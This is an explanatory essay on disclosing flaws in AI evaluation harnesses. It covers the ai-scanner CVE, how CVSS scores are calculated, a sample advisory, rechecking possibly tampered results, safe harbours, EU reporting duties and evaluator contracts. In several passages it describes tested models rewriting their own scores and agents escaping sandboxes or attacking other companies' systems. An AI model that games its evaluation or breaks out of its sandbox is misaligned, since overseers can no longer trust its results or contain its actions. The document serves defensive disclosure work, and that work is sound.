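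An operator needs these facts to judge the danger. If only one person can log in to a copy of ai-scanner, an outsider can do little with the flaw unless they steal that login. A shared server is much more exposed. 0DIN designed the tool to store API keys for each system it tests and to serve multiple organisations from one deployment. It encrypts their data at rest, but that doesn't help much if an attacker can also take the encryption keys.

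The short description also leaves out which settings matter. The scanner can test a model through its API or operate a browser to test a chatbot on a web page, and the component's name suggests it belongs to the browser feature. An operator who uses only APIs can't tell from the description whether the flaw affects them. The description is more useful to attackers than to most operators, because attackers can use the component's name to find the relevant code.

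Many people will see only this version. For example, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats it word for word in *CVE-2026-41512* (2026) and adds little beyond the severity, type and dates. A maintainer could write a more helpful description in fewer words: "In ai-scanner 1.0.0 to 1.4.0, any logged-in user can run commands on the server and read its API keys. Upgrade to 1.4.1."

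Users of ai-scanner also got conflicting accounts of whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Security Point Break mentions reports of real attacks on ai-scanner but gives no source for them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw about three hours after the CVE record appeared and listed only a proof of concept. Operators who read both can't tell whether upgrading is enough or they should also look for an intruder.

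### The gap between the fix and the warning

GitHub reserved the CVE identifier on 20 April 2026 and published the record on 8 May. The date of the fixed release is less certain. vuln.today's *0Din Scanner* lists the patch as available as of 13 April, while vuln.today's *ai-scanner CVE-2026-41512* (2026) lists "Patch available" on 8 May, citing the EU's vulnerability database. The later date may only be when that database recorded the patch. If the April date is right, the fix was public for 25 days before the CVE record was published.

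Reserving an identifier doesn't warn anybody, because the record contains no details until publication. Until then, anyone who reads the project's code can work out the flaw from the fix, while ordinary users have no particular reason to upgrade. releasealert.dev's *0din-ai/ai-scanner* lists 29 releases, one every two days and 15 hours on average, so users could easily have mistaken version 1.4.1, which contained the fix, for a routine update. People who installed every release were protected without knowing it.

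The timing was also unlucky. 0DIN had made the scanner open source in March, and hunted.space's *Mozilla 0DIN AI Scanner* dates the scanner's launch on Product Hunt, a site that promotes new products, to 9 April. People who tried it that day and didn't upgrade would have kept a vulnerable version.

A maintainer who is still waiting for an identifier can publish the advisory with the fix and add the identifier later. An advisory that lacks one for a few days is a much smaller problem than users going unwarned for weeks.

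### How CVSS 3.1 works

Advisories usually give a CVSS score, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* contains the rules for the version used for ai-scanner.

The severity score in an advisory is normally the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case across all installations. It is calculated from eight metrics. Seven have numerical values, and the eighth, scope, determines which formulas apply. Optional temporal metrics can adjust the score for things that change over time, such as whether a patch exists, and optional environmental metrics can adjust it for one organisation's circumstances.

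| Metric | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs first | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), high 0.27 (0.50 if scope changes) |
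| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope, the least obvious of these, changes if a flaw in something under one security authority harms something under another. A security authority is a mechanism that controls access, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. A flaw that lets code break out of a sandbox and read the host's files therefore changes the scope.

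The calculation first combines the three kinds of loss into an impact sub-score (ISS):

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score, scope unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
- Base score, scope changed = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

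The result is capped at 10, then rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the same equations.

### Three calculations

Suppose a user opens a malicious file, which then runs code with the user's permissions. The vector, a compact list of the chosen values, begins AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R. The attack is local because it works through a file on the victim's machine, and it needs a user to open the file but no earlier access. The vector ends S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, because the scope doesn't change and all three losses are high:

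1. ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148.
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873.
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835.
4. The sum is 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8.

This is the score of the Autolabel flaw, in which a cell in a table of labels could run as code. If the same file ran its code inside a sandbox and the code escaped, the scope would change from S:U to S:C. With every other value the same, the impact rises to 6.048, and multiplying the new sum by 1.08 gives 8.513, which rounds up to 8.6.

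The vector for ai-scanner differs from that of the sandbox escape in three values, none of which changes the impact. The attack works over a network (AV:N) and needs no help from another user (UI:N). The attacker must log in first (PR:L), which lowers the exploitability slightly.

| Case | Impact | Exploitability | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file opened by a user | 5.873 | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
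| The same file with a sandbox escape | 6.048 | 1.835 | 8.513 | 8.6 |
| ai-scanner | 6.048 | 3.110 | 9.890 | 9.9 |

GCVE (2026) reproduces NVD's sub-scores for ai-scanner, 6.0 for impact and 3.1 for exploitability, which agree with this calculation.

FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "High" and scores of 9.0 or higher "Critical". Without the change of scope, ai-scanner's flaw would score 8.8 and fall from Critical to High. The CVE record doesn't explain the change, and the reason isn't obvious, because FIRST counts a database used by only one application as part of that application's scope. The reason may be the risk to other organisations on the same server. When one judgment changes a flaw's category, a sentence explaining it in the advisory would help.

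Small differences between scores mean little. FIRST's experts assigned real vulnerabilities to severity groups, then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche to fit the formulas to those groups, accepting errors of up to half a point. The difference between an 8.2 and a 7.8 is therefore not enough reason for an operator to fix one this week and leave the other until next month.

### What the score leaves out

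CVSS has a metric for the loss of confidential information but not for the value of that information. An ai-scanner server holding a single API key with a five-dollar spending limit would get the same 9.9 score as one holding keys to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards.

Operators can use the environmental metrics to correct this, but they can barely raise a score that is already so high. If they rate the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, the score for ai-scanner falls to 8.3. Rating all three as medium or high gives the same score, 10.0, because the losses are already at their maximum. The small rise from 9.9 comes from a slightly different formula and does not reflect the value of the keys. FIRST places financial losses and threats to life outside CVSS and expects organisations to weigh them separately.

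The score also reflects little of the harm from decisions that rest on corrupted results. Suppose a flaw lets a tested model rewrite its own verdict but reveals no secrets and damages nothing else. A reasonable vector would be AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N, which scores 5.5, or "Medium". Treating the grader as a separate security authority raises this to 6.5, still "Medium". Yet a company might release a dangerous model because of the false verdict. An operator who rates integrity as highly important can raise the 5.5 to 7.3, but most people see only the published score. The maintainer should state in the advisory's first lines that the flaw can falsify results.

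The temporal metrics partly reflect how likely an attack is, which the base score leaves out. ai-scanner's score drops from 9.9 to 8.9 after accounting for the proof of concept in circulation and the official fix. GCVE also lists a forecast from EPSS, a separate system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. On 21 May, the EPSS estimate for ai-scanner was 0.3%. That is reassuring for a typical user, but less so for an organisation whose keys would interest even one determined attacker.

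The CVSS base score doesn't reflect how many installations are vulnerable. If a flaw works only with an unusual setting, CVSS scores it as if that setting were switched on. Operators can't tell from the score which settings are affected, so the advisory has to describe them.

CVSS 4.0, the newer version, partly fixes the problem with scope. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that it rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It also adds supplemental metrics, which give context but don't change the score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. For example, OSV's *GHSA-9q28-ghcr-c4x3* (2026) lists a flaw in PraisonAI, a tool for building AI agents, at 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under 4.0. An advisory should therefore name the version and print the whole vector, which FIRST requires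 of anyone who publishes a score.

### A model advisory

The advisory below is for the invented harness in which two scenario-file settings could run code. The product name, version numbers and setting names are also invented.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Loading a scenario file can run code on the host in ExampleHarness |
| Severity | High. CVSS 3.1 score 7.8. The vector is AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R for the attack, followed by S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H for the scope and the losses. The flaw can also falsify test results, which the score does not reflect. |
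| Affected versions and settings | Versions 2.3.0 to 2.7.1 with any configuration, including automated jobs that load scenario files from proposed changes. Earlier versions do not have the flaw. |
| Attacker and precondition | Anyone who can get you to load a scenario file that they wrote or edited. They do not need an account on your machine. |
| Consequence | The code runs as soon as the file loads, outside the sandbox and with your permissions. It can read your API keys and change stored logs and scores. |
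| Fix | Upgrade to 2.7.2. If you build container images that include ExampleHarness, rebuild them. |
| Workaround | Load other people's files only on a disposable machine that holds no valuable keys or results. Cutting off the sandbox's network does not help. |
| Signs of past use | Search every scenario file you have loaded with an affected version, including deleted and replaced copies, for code in the settings `title_format` or `result_format`. Look for programs or network connections that started while a file was loading. We know of no attacks so far. Finding no signs does not rule one out, because the code could have deleted them. |
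| Keys to replace | If you find such a file, revoke every credential that the account running ExampleHarness could read. |
| Results to recheck | If you find such a file, do not rely on any result stored on that machine since it first loaded the file, including results of other tests. |
| Credit | A. Researcher reported the flaw in `title_format`. The maintainers found the flaw in `result_format`. |
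| Further details | We will publish a technical description in two weeks. Until then, write to our security address if you find a suspicious file. |

The first six items belong in any advisory. An older advisory for Electron, a framework for desktop applications, covers some of them well. As reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, it lists a fixed version for each of four release lines and states that no workaround exists within an application, so users know they have to upgrade.

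Information about past exploitation, exposed keys and affected results matters more for a harness than for most software. Maintainers often leave it out when they announce a fix only in a list of changes. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.1* (2026), the release notes for another AI security testing tool, covers a credential leak in one line, which states that the tool now masks tokens in one of its responses. The notes on the leak don't include who could have seen those tokens or whether users should replace them.

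An advisory should credit whoever found the vulnerability, because credit costs nothing and is the only reward many finders get. The CVE record for ai-scanner names no finder and lists the method of discovery as "unknown". Some finders prefer to stay anonymous, so the maintainer should ask before naming anyone.

### Rechecking past results

Anyone who could run code on the host could also have changed the results stored there, and upgrading doesn't repair them. The operator has to work out the period when results could have been changed. For the invented flaw, it starts when the machine first loaded a suspicious file. For ai-scanner, where the attack came from a logged-in user, it may have to start from the day the operator installed the tool. The period ends with the upgrade only if the attacker left nothing behind, so a machine with signs of an attack needs to be rebuilt.

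Results that support important decisions should come before those from, say, a student's practice run. 0DIN suggests that companies scan a product before it goes live and offers the reports as evidence for compliance teams. If an attacker lowered the recorded success rate of the scan's test attacks, a company could launch a chatbot with a weakness that the scan had found.

Copies of the scanner's results held elsewhere are good evidence of whether the results are sound. The scanner can forward its results to a separate logging system such as Splunk, and an operator who used this feature can compare the two sets. If they differ, one of them has changed. If they match, the results are probably sound, although an attacker could have altered a result before the scanner sent it. The operator may also be able to identify a test that never ran from the model provider's records, because that test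 would have produced no requests.

Repeating all the tests on a clean installation is the most convincing check, but it can be expensive. Repeating a random sample will reveal widespread tampering but will probably miss a single altered result. If an attacker changed 20 of 400 results, repeating 55 randomly chosen tests gives about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20. Models don't answer identically every time, so a few differences are normal, and the operator should look for differences that mostly favour the same outcome. Before a decision to release a model, testers should repeat every test that could change the decision.

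If there are no signs of an attack, repeating every test would usually be excessive. The operator can repeat the few tests behind major decisions and note in the other reports that an affected version of the tool produced them. Anyone who received a result that turns out to be wrong should get a correction, even if a decision based on it can't be reversed.

### How much detail to publish

The argument for publishing everything at once is that defenders need it. An operator with several hundred downloaded scenario files can't search them without knowing what to look for. Full details also let developers of similar tools check for the same mistake and let outside experts check whether the fix is complete. Attackers can learn a great deal from a public patch anyway. OSV's *CVE-2026-41512* (2026) lists the ten affected releases of ai-scanner and the first fixed one, so anyone can see which two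 versions to compare.

The argument for waiting is that not every attacker will make that comparison. FIRST points out that easy-to-use exploit code lets unskilled people become potential attackers. AI tools have weakened this argument, but copying a finished exploit is still easier than directing a model to write one.

Delaying publication helps only if users know they should upgrade. Both CISA and NVD tag GitHub's advisory for ai-scanner as containing an exploit. If the fixed version came out on 13 April, users had 25 days to install it before publication, but few would have known to hurry without a public warning. The attack details and the warning arrived together, so cautious users gained very little from the wait.

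When a vendor won't give certain details about a flaw, NVD's analysts assume the worst case in scoring it, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. A vague advisory can therefore make a flaw look more serious than it is, and operators may interrupt important tests unnecessarily.

On release day, maintainers should publish what operators need to tell whether they are exposed or have already been attacked. For ai-scanner, this would include whether the browser feature had to be in use and what traces an attack leaves in the server's logs. Maintainers can wait about two weeks before publishing a working exploit or an explanation of how to build one, including the exact text that triggers the ai-scanner flaw.

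Holding back details works less well for a very simple flaw. In the model advisory, naming the two settings reveals most of the attack, because an attacker only has to put a program in one of them. Naming them is still better than supplying a checking tool that finds suspicious files without explaining why, since it lets every operator check their files with an ordinary text search on the first day. The tool's code would be as public as the patch, and some operators would hesitate to run another new program on a machine they no longer trust. Holding back details makes more sense when a flaw takes several difficult steps to exploit, particularly if operators can recognise an attack from its effects.

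## Legal protection, legal duties and confidential findings

A researcher who finds a flaw in a harness may keep quiet for fear of being sued or losing the account the research depends on. A company that sells the harness may have to report the same flaw to the authorities within a day of learning that someone has exploited it. An evaluator who finds the flaw while working for an AI developer may have signed a contract that forbids mentioning it to anyone else.

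### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to sue or ban a finder who keeps to stated rules. The rules usually list the systems a finder may test, forbid reading other people's data and call for a private report before publication. In return, the organisation treats the testing as authorised. This matters because laws against hacking generally depend on whether the computer's owner permitted the access.

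The promise binds only the organisation that makes it, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes US Justice Department guidelines from 2022 under which "good-faith security research should not be charged". The department defines such research as testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. The guidelines are reassuring for careful finders in the United States, but they are instructions to federal prosecutors and don't bind individual states or other countries.

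An organisation also cannot make promises on behalf of third parties. For example, OpenAI could have authorised someone to test its package proxy, but not to use a stolen token to access Hugging Face's servers. A finder who notices that a flaw gives access to someone else's system should stop there and report the flaw.

### Proposals for AI research

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research that followed the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers from having their accounts suspended for that research. The technical safe harbour has no close equivalent for most software, because a finder can usually test their own copy. The most capable AI models run on their developers' servers, so a company can end a research project by closing an account, without going to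 court. When they made the proposal, leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws in their models, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

People who misuse models might claim to be researchers, and the proposal offered companies two ways to deal with this. Companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account, or they could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Approval in advance is better at keeping impostors out, but it favours people with connections, which was one of the paper's own complaints about existing access programmes. Appeals are open to everyone but help only after the research has stopped. They also need a judge from outside the company, because if the company alone decides what counts as good faith, researchers can rely on its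 promise least when their findings embarrass it.

The evidence for the problem came largely from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. The researchers described people choosing less contentious topics or sharing findings only with close contacts. These accounts are enough to show that some research was lost, but not how much.

A follow-up paper in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by many of the same researchers, made three proposals:

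- Researchers should use standard flaw reports and agreed rules of engagement.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include legal safe harbours.
- The field should build shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects.

The FLARE-AI form attempts to provide the standard report and the shared infrastructure. The safe harbours are harder to provide because only the companies can grant them. Anonymity can partly protect a finder who has no safe harbour, but Longpre and colleagues, in their survey for FLARE-AI, found that only three of 12 existing reporting systems allowed it. An anonymous finder also gives up public credit, and the maintainers may be unable to ask how to reproduce the flaw.

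### What AI vendors' policies contain

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, provide the best count of what companies offer in their disclosure policies. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, leaving out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its own site, on bug bounty platforms (which handle paid vulnerability reports) and through search engines. They sorted each policy's contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and mostly agreed.

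They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the companies, or 36%. 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws.

Some form of safe harbour appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. These figures imply that about one in five of the 264 companies offered one. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers that have promised in their disclosure policies not to sue over security research that follows their rules. The percentages don't show that the 2024 proposal had any effect, since companies with policies on AI also had fuller policies in most other respects. A company that promises not to sue may still close a researcher's account.

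Many policies also leave researchers to work out what the law requires. Among the policies that didn't mention AI, 36% told researchers to comply with the law or with similar requirements, and three-quarters of those named no specific law.

A finder also needs to know what the policy covers. The table shows how many companies explicitly accepted or excluded some kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
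|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The most common reasons for an exclusion were that the finder hadn't shown a real security impact, the model was behaving as expected, and nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. The numbers are small because few companies took a position on any one kind of flaw.

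On this evidence, a company that accepts AI reports should readily accept one about a harness that leaks keys or lets code out of its sandbox, since these are conventional failures in a new setting. Acceptance is less certain for a scoring flaw, which may expose no data. Asana, for example, excludes AI bugs with "no measurable security impact". Piao and colleagues found that companies accepted flaws most consistently when the policy described them by the security property they broke. So the finder should report that a tested model can alter stored results, which is a failure of integrity, and not merely that the benchmark is easy to cheat on.

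The study covers only commercial vendors, so it doesn't describe the policies of public bodies such as AISI or non-profits such as METR, both of which publish testing tools. It also records only what companies had written by August 2025, and a company may do more than it has written. Cursor, for instance, had fixed some AI flaws even though its policy didn't mention them.

### When a laboratory publishes the harness

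A publisher's disclosure policy doesn't automatically cover the harnesses it publishes. Many policies apply to a list of products and websites, which may not include an open-source tool from the research department. A policy may instead cover everything the company owns, or the tool may have its own policy, as OpenAI's Promptfoo does. Anthropic accepted and fixed the flaw in MCP Inspector, which suggests that large developers will often deal with serious reports about free tools. But accepting a report doesn't mean the developer had promised legal protection before the research began.

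This uncertainty matters less for much harness research, because a finder who downloads an open-source harness and tests it on their own computer isn't entering anyone else's system, and open-source licences allow people to study and change the code. The legal risk grows when the finder accesses a system the laboratory runs, such as a shared log viewer or a hosted testing service. The finder should ask the laboratory in writing whether its safe harbour applies before doing that.

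A more common risk is losing an account with a model provider. To show that a tested model can break out of a harness, a finder may have to ask a commercial model to attack the sandbox, and the model's provider may see only a customer trying to hack something. A provider with no connection to the harness could still close the account. A technical safe harbour from the harness's publisher wouldn't prevent this, because only the model provider can promise to keep the account open. The finder can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing the model with a script, as BenchJack did, or by using a model that runs on their own machine.

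### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Disclosure policies are mostly voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, makes some reports compulsory. As adopted, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, so maintainers should check whether the dates or procedure have changed.

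The duties fall on manufacturers, meaning anyone who markets a product under their own name in the course of a commercial activity. This includes software companies, as well as manufacturers based outside the EU that supply the EU market. A free product can still be commercial, for example if the company makes its money from paid support. The reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before those duties took effect.

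An actively exploited vulnerability triggers a report, and so does a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an intruder taking over the server that builds new releases. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
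|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer sends these through an online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users about the problem and what they can do about it.

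A researcher's private report doesn't trigger the duty if nobody has attacked the flaw, so most embargoes can run as before. But if attacks begin on day 10 of an embargo and the manufacturer finds out, it has a day to warn the authorities and may have to warn users before the patch is ready. No agreement with the researcher can cancel that duty, so an embargo agreement with a company that sells in the EU should acknowledge it.

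#### A company and three volunteers

If a company that sells a harness to customers in the EU learns at nine o'clock on Monday that someone has used a malicious scenario file to steal a customer's API keys, the early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and the fuller notification by nine on Thursday. If the company releases a fix the following Monday, the final report is due within 14 days of the release. Small companies have the same duties, although the authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

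The three volunteers in the earlier worked example sell nothing, so they are not manufacturers and have no duty to report. Donations wouldn't change that unless the volunteers set out to make a profit. But a company that builds their harness into its own product is the manufacturer of that product, and has to report if attackers exploit the flaw in it. From December 2027, the company must also tell the volunteers about any flaw it finds in their code and share any fix it develops. The volunteers may therefore get more reports, though some should come with a patch.

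An open-source software steward falls between the two. It is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but doesn't sell it. A steward has to report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, and severe incidents only if they affect systems it provides for that development. It can't be fined. This treatment seems about right for a foundation that mainly pays for servers and organises meetings.

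Inspect is harder to classify because companies use it in their work, but AISI has no obvious commercial purpose in giving it away. The Act also allows voluntary reports, so AISI could warn the European authorities about an exploited flaw without first settling its legal status.

#### Whether a tested model is a malicious actor

The definition of active exploitation assumes an attacker with bad intentions, but a tested model and the operator who started the test may both have none. On a narrow reading, a flaw that only tested models have exploited would never need to be reported. The July attacks on Artifactory happened before the reporting duty applied, so the question didn't arise.

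A narrow reading is plausible when an agent breaks a sandbox in a test of whether it can. The Act's introductory text exempts vulnerabilities that people discover through good-faith testing, and the operator has in effect agreed to the attack. The narrow reading is much less plausible once agents have used the flaw against systems whose owners did not agree to be attacked. Other users are in the same danger whether or not the attacker was a person, and a manufacturer that is unsure has little to lose by reporting voluntarily.

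### Flaws found under contract

Evaluators who test unreleased models usually work under a contract, which can protect them better than a public policy because it names the people, systems and dates. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what such contracts might contain. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Participants included staff of AI developers and evaluators, and Google supported the project.

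Hurel and colleagues studied how giving evaluators access to a model could lead to theft, leaks or misuse. They distinguish three levels of access: sending the model questions, seeing part of its internals, and having full access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They found some risk at every level. Even an evaluator who can only send questions may hold a password that someone else could steal.

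Two of their ratings apply directly to harnesses. They rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data and results as high, and this can happen when testers share logs. They also rate as high the risk that a backdoor in a tool connected to the model gives an attacker long-term access. But the same part of the table has no rating for stolen credentials, even though the report elsewhere lists this as a risk of the same kind of access. Harnesses hold API keys and have leaked them, so credential theft deserved at least a medium rating. The ratings are the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

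Under their suggested contract terms, evaluators would agree to follow a responsible disclosure procedure, report breaches, destroy data at the end and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. Developers would protect good-faith research through a liability waiver or a safe harbour. Evaluators' access would expire on a set date.

These terms mainly govern what the developer and the evaluator owe each other, but the test harness often belongs to someone else. Suppose an evaluator testing an unreleased model sees it rewrite its own score through a flaw in an open-source harness. The evaluator can tell the developer, but if the contract treats everything learned during the test as confidential, the evaluator may not be free to tell the harness's maintainers. Other organisations would then keep relying on false scores.

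The contract should therefore let evaluators report flaws in third-party software to its maintainers immediately, without the client's approval. The report needn't name the client or the model, since the maintainers only need to reproduce the flaw. Even an anonymous report could reveal that a new model has unusual hacking skills, which a developer might object to, but the evaluator can usually avoid this by reproducing the flaw with a short script and not mentioning any model.

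### Who controls the published report

OpenAI's 2026 agreements with evaluators show how much publication terms can vary, even at one company. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about the test. Lawyers and security staff can judge whether a sentence reveals a secret, but a communications department protects the company's reputation, so requiring its approval is harder to justify on security grounds.

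METR and Redwood Research then took part in a pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separate from their review of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. Soni and Mehraj of Reuters report that OpenAI received the full findings in a private 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact to remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although some earlier evaluations had allowed them to. They said they expected more transparency in future.

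Some later terms were better. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

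#### The case for confidentiality

Publishing a detailed account of weak safeguards before the company has fixed them could help an attacker, or a model with access to the same systems. The account may also contain trade secrets. Soni and Mehraj report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking such information to rivals, and Hurel and colleagues describe developers restricting outside access because of security concerns. Without confidentiality, there might be no report to publish. Employees probably also speak more openly if they know a casual remark won't be published under their employer's name.

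The private report from the pilot was also immediately useful because OpenAI could act on it. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. A public report of the same length might have taken months to negotiate and contained less information.

#### The case for independent publication

METR and Redwood said they had not verified those fixes, and readers who have only the summary can't check them either. Private findings generally have this weakness, because the company that has to make the repairs is also the main source on whether it has made them. Customers, regulators and others outside the company may be relying on those safeguards.

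Control over publication also affects how far readers can trust a favourable report. If a company can remove findings without readers knowing, a summary that lists no serious problems could mean that the evaluators found none or that the company cut them. This also hurts companies that have never removed anything improperly, because readers can't distinguish them from companies that have. And evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their wording before anyone asks them to.

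Security can justify withholding details but rarely justifies hiding that something is missing. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions therefore removes much of the problem with little harm to OpenAI, and every such contract should include at least that right. The restriction on employees' statements is also reasonable, as long as evaluators can report a refusal.

Confidentiality agreements, unlike embargoes, can last for years, so contracts could also borrow the deadline from vulnerability disclosure. Evaluators could publish a redacted finding once the company has fixed the weakness, or after 90 days if it hasn't. They could withhold trade secrets permanently, and other details for as long as those would help an attacker. If the two sides disagree about what is still dangerous, a body that both trust with the full report, such as AISI, could decide. Developers may resist giving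 an outsider the final decision, but if they keep it themselves, readers should treat the report as a company document to which independent experts contributed.
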